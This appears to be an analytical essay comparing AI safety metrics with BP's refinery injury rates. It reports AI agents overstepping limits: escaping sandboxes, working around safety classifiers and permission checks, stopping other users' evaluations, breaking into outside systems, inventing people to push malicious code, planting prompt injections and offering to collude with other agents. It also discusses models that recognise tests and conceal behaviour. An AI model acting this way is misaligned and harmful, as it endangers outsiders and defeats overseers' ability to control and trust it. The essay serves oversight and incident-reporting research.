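| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four tasks and means very little.

OpenAI runs a similar test, in which a model working on difficult hacking problems has the chance to take a forbidden shortcut. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, kept to the rules 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for its predecessor, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack*. At the newer model's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 700 violations.

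OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol for misaligned behaviour, which means acting against the intentions of the developer or user.

When an AI model goes outside its sandbox, usually nobody is hurt, but the controls meant to prevent something worse have failed. In that respect it is closer to a loss of containment than to a cut hand, and a drop in how often it happens is better news than a drop in rude or inaccurate answers would be.

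A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suspicion of being in an evaluation appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21 to 3.1 per cent might therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though the figures don't measure how much.

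### Dangerous capabilities and overall risk

Developers do not judge safety by minor failures alone. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes 45 pages to evaluations of catastrophic risk and hacking ability, and 18 to harmful answers, needless refusals, bias and users' wellbeing. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, but these suggest that the company does not assume a polite chatbot is a safe one.

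For severe risks, developers test what a model can do, then compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

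OpenAI has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for hacking and at High for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

The tests behind these judgements are sometimes inconclusive. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that had reduced safety training by having it plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic drew no conclusion, because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

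Finally, in the September card, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because it was less certain after disclosures about how its models had behaved in hacking evaluations. So at least once in 2026, a developer raised its estimate of catastrophic risk in response to failures that fell well short of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest argument for such a judgement. It divides the case into numbered claims and states their likelihoods in words. One claim is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, deliberately bad training, the training actually used and test results. Each alone reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the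 stronger claim if they are independent, but they may not be, because a model that recognised tests and hid its behaviour would weaken more than one of them. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

### How the measurements compare

Developers report on common failures and severe risks about equally often, because both appear in the same system cards. Anthropic published cards on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. It also expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and says these reports cover its security and other safeguards as well as the models. Developers monitor minor failures more continuously, since classifiers check requests and answers all the time.

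The larger difference is in precision. A developer can report a harmless response rate to two decimal places, but it describes catastrophic risk as "low" or by naming a threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities also produce exact numbers. In one, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. But this test measures how well a model finds flaws, and the chance of a disastrous cyberattack also depends on who uses the model, the safeguards around it and how well others defend themselves.

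Thresholds also stop being informative once a model passes the highest one. In September, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level, for hacking. It called the GPT-6.2 models its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks, but it could not rate them any higher. Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August report announced updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in one report as in the next.

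The precise figures can also mislead. If a model passed all of 1,800 tests, and the tests were independent and typical of real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 (with 95 per cent confidence). A popular model handles far more than 1,800 requests. In a September addition to its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

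Both kinds of result are public, but outsiders can check the common failures more easily. Anyone can send harmful requests to a public chatbot and see how it responds. Checking a judgement about biological weapons requires experts, and often access to a version of the model without safeguards. The public edition of Anthropic's August report is also redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons could help someone make one.

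Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers allow deeper access, they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework" and propose independent audits of whole companies, including their security and how they make decisions about safety. Developers already use some outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a tester who examines only the model may learn little about the company.

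### How databases find their cases

System cards mostly describe tests done before release. To study harm after release, researchers depend largely on public databases, which collect cases in a way that favours visible failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main databases.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of the people who submit the most. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so it can include near misses and unproven claims. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), searches reputable news media. The AIAAIC Repository includes only events that have become public.

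The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. It sorts the cases by cause, including whether a person or the AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional. It also sorts them by type of harm, using seven broad domains divided into 24 smaller ones.

A case gets into one of these collections only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a journalist or the database. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will easily meet all three conditions. If a program wrongly turns down loan applicants, the harm may go unnoticed because each applicant sees only one refusal. A developer that stops an agent from breaking into another system may have the best record of the event but no reason to submit it.

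A rise in the number of cases could therefore mean more harm, more use of AI, more news coverage or more active volunteers. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. A faulty medical chatbot that misleads 10,000 patients could add either 1 or 10,000 to the total, depending on the answer.

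The mix of minor and severe incidents is just as hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has applied none of them to all its cases, so a breakdown by severity describes only the cases that someone has classified. Even a complete breakdown would cover only the incidents people reported, and minor harms that draw little attention are probably the rarest among them.

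Automatic monitoring by companies would fill only some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These were operational incidents at companies that were monitoring their systems closely. Small harms spread across many users are likely to be harder to detect.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that AI safety work pays too much attention to visible failures. They worry about errors that look plausible and become part of normal work. For example, an office may stop checking an AI system's answers after months of good ones. Each good answer increases people's reliance, while serious errors are too rare to correct it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and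 how much they should.

Their essay offers no new data and no estimate of how common this is. It is also a little unfair to current system cards, which cover long conversations, deception and attempts to evade monitoring as well as shocking answers. But a developer's tests can't show whether a hospital or a bank has stopped checking what the model tells it, and such a case would probably reach a database only after something had gone badly wrong.

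### What the law requires developers to report

Some governments require AI developers to report certain incidents, which should reveal cases that journalists never hear about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the laws differ in which events count.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name for a reportable event | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Events that count | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; death or injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
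| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| Events without harm | Only the deception | None |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version of the bill tied incidents to much larger harms, with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

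The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm than California's SB 53, which applies only to frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and mostly concerns catastrophes. If an AI system rejected job applicants because of their race, the EU law might require the company to report a breach of fundamental rights, but SB 53 would not require a report.

Neither law requires companies to report near misses in general. SB 53 comes closest, with a clause covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The developer is normally the first to judge whether those conditions apply.

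The other clauses can miss serious failures that hurt nobody. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it works, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under SB 53, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Likewise, if an agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, the clause on loss of control would apply only if somebody got hurt. American refineries count a large enough gas leak as a Tier 1 event even if it disperses harmlessly, and the theft of a model is at least as good a warning as such a leak.

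### Proposals to count near misses

Sidhu and colleagues note that older hazardous industries record near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They discuss a 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting by Dixon and Frase, which counts near misses as incidents. Each report would record the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the surrounding circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues offer their own reporting template and monitoring guidelines, but do not settle how to distinguish an incident from a near miss.

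Developers already publish some near misses voluntarily. In the September card, Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it "for transparency". While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with those checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the individual outputs it monitored. Anthropic believed the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

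Anthropic's summary does not give the number of completions, but even at a rate that low, 50 million completions could produce nearly 5,000 events. A regulator that asked for a report on each would soon have more than it could read, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff at AI companies already face many automatic alerts. A requirement to report everything could also discourage companies from looking closely, because those with the best monitoring would report the most near misses.

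A workable scheme would have to select the most serious cases, as Hale advised industry to do, such as those where only one remaining safeguard prevented harm. This is easier at a refinery, where engineers know from past explosions how a leak becomes a fire. AI developers must judge which events are dangerous without having seen the disasters they are trying to prevent.

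## How far the lesson of BP applies to AI

AI developers could repeat BP's mistake by taking a fall in minor failures as a sign that severe ones have become less likely. Minor failures, such as rude or false answers, are frequent and visible, so developers measure them and train their models to avoid them. Severe failures, such as an agent attacking another company's computers, may have different causes. If they do, a falling count of minor failures is weak evidence about severe ones, just as BP's falling injury rate was weak evidence about explosions.

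### Who makes the argument

The lesson is well established for BP. In *Introduction*, Hopkins and Maslen point out that a company can attend to one kind of hazard and not the other. They call this the essence of the problem in both BP disasters, but they were not writing about AI.

People who apply industrial safety to AI tend to use other disasters. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw on the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still have a catastrophe. (Texas City is a poor example of that, because people there skipped the review before the restart and signed for alarm checks they had not finished.)

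In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make an argument closer to the one about injury rates. They object that AI developers equate benchmarks, or standard tests, for bias, toxicity and alignment with safety. They argue that a benchmark describes one component, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar case and relies heavily on Nancy Leveson, who sat on the Baker Panel. It separates reliability from safety. A facial recognition system can be very reliable and still help someone persecute a minority. A weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. By this distinction, a low rate of harmful answers measures a model's reliability rather than its safety. Dobbe concludes that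 nobody can call a model safe without considering where people use it. That seems right for most uses, but a model that could help almost anyone make a biological weapon would be dangerous in nearly any setting.

The closest argument is in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it as the author's own opinion. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which people notice in normal operation, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not notice a flat spare until he needs it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open for a long time before someone has to close it in an emergency.

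The engineer's main worry is that training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. Developers run tests that give a model an incentive to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, the number of recorded failures falls whether the model has learned to be honest or to recognise the tests and deceive more skilfully.

The essay does not mention BP, but BP's workers had parallel reasons for not reporting injuries. The AI version could be harder to detect. A worker who hid a cut hand knew he had hidden it, and an investigator could ask him about it later, as the Telos consultants asked people at Texas City what they feared. A developer can question a model too, but has less reason to trust the answer.

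None of these writers tested whether AI developers misread minor failures the way BP's executives misread injury rates. That comparison is an inference from their arguments, and there are good objections to it.

### The same model, the same training

Falls and explosions at a refinery mostly involve different equipment, whereas an AI model's minor and severe failures come from the same network after the same training. If training makes a model generally more careful to stay within its instructions, it should reduce both small and large violations.

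Some test results fit this. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment. Reckless actions and needless refusals both fell substantially, and the model was more honest about flaws in its code. But these results don't show that failures Anthropic can't measure also fell. Anthropic also noted "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

Some severe failures also look like bigger versions of minor ones. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. This was only a nuisance, but an agent that ignores warnings on a company's test server might also ignore them on a hospital's computers.

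Small and large oversteps by AI agents involve the same hazard, as with Hale's crane, so a count of the small ones is probably more informative about the large ones than a count of cuts and falls is about explosions. This reasoning doesn't apply to rude answers, which have little in common with an attack on a computer network except that they come from the same model.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that improving one aspect of an AI system's safety often doesn't reduce the overall risk, because advances in general ability can improve the safety scores. This problem has no obvious counterpart at a refinery. A more capable model makes fewer minor errors because it misunderstands fewer requests and gets fewer facts wrong, but it may also be better at breaking into computers.

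Cutting a refinery's maintenance budget makes both falls and fires more likely, whereas making an AI model more capable may reduce minor failures while increasing the damage a severe one can do. Both kinds of failure would then share a cause, but a drop in minor failures would wrongly suggest that severe failures had become less of a threat.

### Better alignment and greater risk

Anthropic reached nearly this conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card of 7 April 2026, Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also wrote that it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date". Both statements appear in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

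Anthropic explained the combination by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably by taking them up harder mountains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* said more simply that a more capable model can do more harm if it fails. In a separate risk report, Anthropic added that people were using the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that its hacking skill made it better at getting round restrictions.

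Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, summarised the evidence as showing that the model takes the same overeager or mistaken actions as earlier models, but less often than ever before. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how risk can be greater even when such actions are rarer.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Tasks with a reckless action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
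| Reckless actions in a year | 100 | 250 |
| Reckless actions that cause serious harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Cases of serious harm in a year | 1 | 5 |

The rate of reckless actions falls by 75 per cent, but serious harm increases fivefold. Unlike the earlier example, this one involves only one hazard, so it doesn't depend on everyday accidents outnumbering process accidents. It works even if the objection about shared causes is entirely correct. This would be unusual at a refinery, where the quantity of flammable liquid doesn't normally grow tenfold while the injury rate improves.

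*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests a way to allow for part of this, using how often people make each kind of harmful request:

expected frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with fraud, and one in 1,000 real requests is for such help. It will then help with fraud about once in 100,000 requests. If it refuses only 80 per cent of requests about weapons, but these make up one request in 10 million, it will help with weapons about once in 50 million requests. The model is 20 times as likely to comply with a weapons request as with a fraud request, but it helps with fraud 500 times as often because those requests are much more common. Weapons may still matter more, because one success could kill thousands of people. The formula does not account for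 severity, and according to the paper, existing scales of severity have no principled basis.

Mythos Preview is also evidence against the comparison with BP. Anthropic's scores were improving, but unlike BP's executives, it concluded in writing that the risk had gone up. It could do so because it tests for dangerous abilities separately. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic gave the model to partner organisations, presumably so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

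A company can write down the right conclusion and still not act on it. BP warned Britain's safety regulator about the limits of its injury rate but kept using the rate to set managers' pay. To judge an AI developer, outsiders would therefore need documents like BP's contracts and bonus plans. Kroll and colleagues say that AI companies reward releases and growth and that safety reviewers lack a veto. They may be right, but their description is general and includes nothing as specific as the Texas City bonus plan.

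### Attacks on real targets in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly gives agents hacking problems to solve on simulated networks. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, in some cases since 25 July.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems, and left messages offering to work with other agents on the same problem. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

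AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The table breaks these down by model. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved and attributes one of the 10 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
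| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8 per cent depends on which models AISI tested. Another 122 runs of a model that never overstepped would have halved it without making any model safer. The figures for individual models are more useful but imprecise. For Mythos 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 35 per cent. The five other models had about nine runs each on average, and a model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of not showing it in nine runs.

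Even these calculations assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

The figures are also a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the problem couldn't be solved within the rules, which may have pushed agents towards breaking them. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the problem properly. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents were treating the targets as real and when as part of a fictional test.

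Engineers test pressure vessels above their working pressure to see whether they hold, and nobody reads the result as a failure rate for normal operation. AISI's runs are best understood in the same way. They show that two advanced models could do this without being told to, and that one of them did it repeatedly. The difference between the two models is probably real, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the runs were independent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends calling figures like these observed frequencies instead of probabilities, and that would be sensible here.

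Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that two other testing organisations, one of them AISI, had found further cases from July of models hacking during tests. In some of them, models compromised outside systems.

### What the earlier scores had shown

Mythos 5 had done well in Anthropic's own tests before July. Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind Mythos Preview's and ahead of all other earlier Claude models'. It also reported that Mythos 5 was better aligned than other developers' models. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's model took the other two.

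This is the closest parallel in 2026 to a refinery with a good injury record and neglected pipes, but it is imperfect. Anthropic's comparison may not have included GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, so a careful reader of the card would not have concluded that the danger was under control. Mythos 5's later results in the weakened sandbox were consistent with that warning.

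One of the good scores shows how easily a test can measure the wrong hazard. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. In July, agents tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems. A model that resists prompt injection may still try it on other systems, which this test does not measure.

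In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had rarely crossed smaller boundaries before then and OpenAI's published scores were improving, the break-in would resemble Texas City. If smaller violations had been common, it would support the accident triangle, because minor events of the same kind would have given a warning. The halving of severe warnings that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra came after the break-in, so it doesn't show which was the case.

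### Hazards nobody has listed

Refinery engineers have a large advantage over AI developers because they know what a refinery can do. The former ExxonMobil engineer describes how they use decades of records to place each hazard on a grid by likelihood and consequence. They can disagree about whether an old tower has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing this year, but they know that towers collapse. In AI, by contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and new kinds of risk.

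Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare this with walking into a minefield. People crossing it have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow allow for those they can't detect. The authors reviewed the safety frameworks of five developers and found that most attempted the first task, some had started on the second, and hardly any addressed the third. They say that oil companies distinguish known risks, which managers have formally accepted or planned for, from unknown ones, and investigate near misses to discover the unknown ones.

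Those frameworks are from 2023 to early 2025, and some of the gaps have narrowed. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its framework because it did not understand the risk well enough, and Collman and colleagues criticised the omission. By September 2026 Anthropic was testing for this risk with simulated influence campaigns.

Unknown hazards would make BP's mistake harder to correct in AI. A manager at Texas City who stopped trusting the injury rate could have asked how many relief valves were overdue for checks. An AI developer who stops trusting the rate of harmless responses can look at tests for weapons and hacking, but has no equivalent check for hazards that nobody has thought of.

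Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the unknown part, even if the number is a guess. A guess is useful because others can challenge it, but it could also become another reassuring figure, particularly if the people who make it want to release the model.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the main problem in past disasters was usually that people knew about the hazards and failed to act on them. They also reject the idea that AI is too new for old safety methods to apply. The BP case supports their argument, because BP's engineers knew about the stack, the gauges and the overdue repairs.

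The incident at AISI was partly a familiar kind of mistake. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents open internet access and accepted it for earlier, weaker models, then failed to revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. But it had not expected agents to use the access against real people, and it said the behaviour was more extensive and more severe than it had anticipated. Changes in the models had changed a known hazard, which does not happen with equipment such as a relief valve.

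### An AI equivalent of loss of containment

In the July runs at AISI, agents took 19 actions beyond what they had permission to do. An injury count like BP's would have recorded zero, because nobody got hurt. A count of sandbox escapes would also have recorded zero, because no agent tried to break out. AISI itself had opened the connection to the internet.

So the best AI counterpart to a loss of containment is probably an unauthorized action by an agent, whether or not it causes harm and whichever route it takes. The limits on what an agent may do are harder to define than the wall of a pipe. A company has to write them down before it can count breaches, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

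The American Petroleum Institute's four tiers could be adapted for agents roughly as follows. This is an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Tier | Event or measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unsanctioned action reaches outside people or systems and could cause serious harm | An agent submits malicious code to a public software project |
| 2 | An unsanctioned action has a smaller effect or stays inside the company | A model shuts down other researchers' evaluations |
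| 3 | One of the company's own safeguards stops the action | A permission check blocks an agent's command |
| 4 | Upkeep of the safeguards | Share of agent runs that someone, or a program, monitors live |

The malicious code belongs in Tier 1 even though the maintainer rejected it. He did not work for AISI, and a company shouldn't get credit when a neighbour happens to notice its leak. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

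A rate also needs a denominator. Refineries use hours worked, while AISI's figures are per run. A company could lower a per-run rate by splitting long tasks into short runs. If an agent oversteps once in ten hours of work, the rate is one in one if the work is a single run, but one in ten if each run lasts an hour. Hours of agent work would be harder to manipulate, though a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour. Whatever the denominator, developers would also need to publish the total number of events, because harm can rise while the rate falls if use grows quickly.

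The time it takes to notice an unsanctioned action may be as useful a measure as how often such actions happen. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the CSB suggested tracking how quickly crews responded to kicks. At AISI, some of the unsanctioned behaviour began up to three days before the alert. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but detection was slow, partly because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

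AISI's planned changes could provide Tier 4 measures. It is introducing live monitoring, adding checks that each problem has a solution within the rules, and requiring staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. An AI developer could report the share of runs that meet each requirement and how long ago anyone last reviewed the decision to allow internet access. Like inspection records at a refinery, these measures would show whether people had done the checks, but not whether the checks would stop a determined agent.

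All these counts can become less reliable when a test is reused, a problem that refineries don't face. If AISI repeated the July exercise next year and found no unsanctioned actions, the improvement might come from the models, the corrected instructions or the tighter network controls. To compare models, AISI would have to keep the test the same. But the longer a test stays the same, the more likely it is that developers will train models on something like it, or that models will recognise it.

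What a company did with the numbers would also matter. Kroll and colleagues describe error budgets at large internet companies. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and once the service has used up that allowance, the company delays new features. Executives can override the rule, but the practice is designed to make this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. It works only if they commit to it before the pressure to launch begins.

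An error budget for agents could allow some Tier 3 events, since a blocked command partly shows that the safeguards work. It should probably allow no attacks on outsiders. AISI stopped all related evaluations and shut off internal access to its most capable models after finding one malicious submission.
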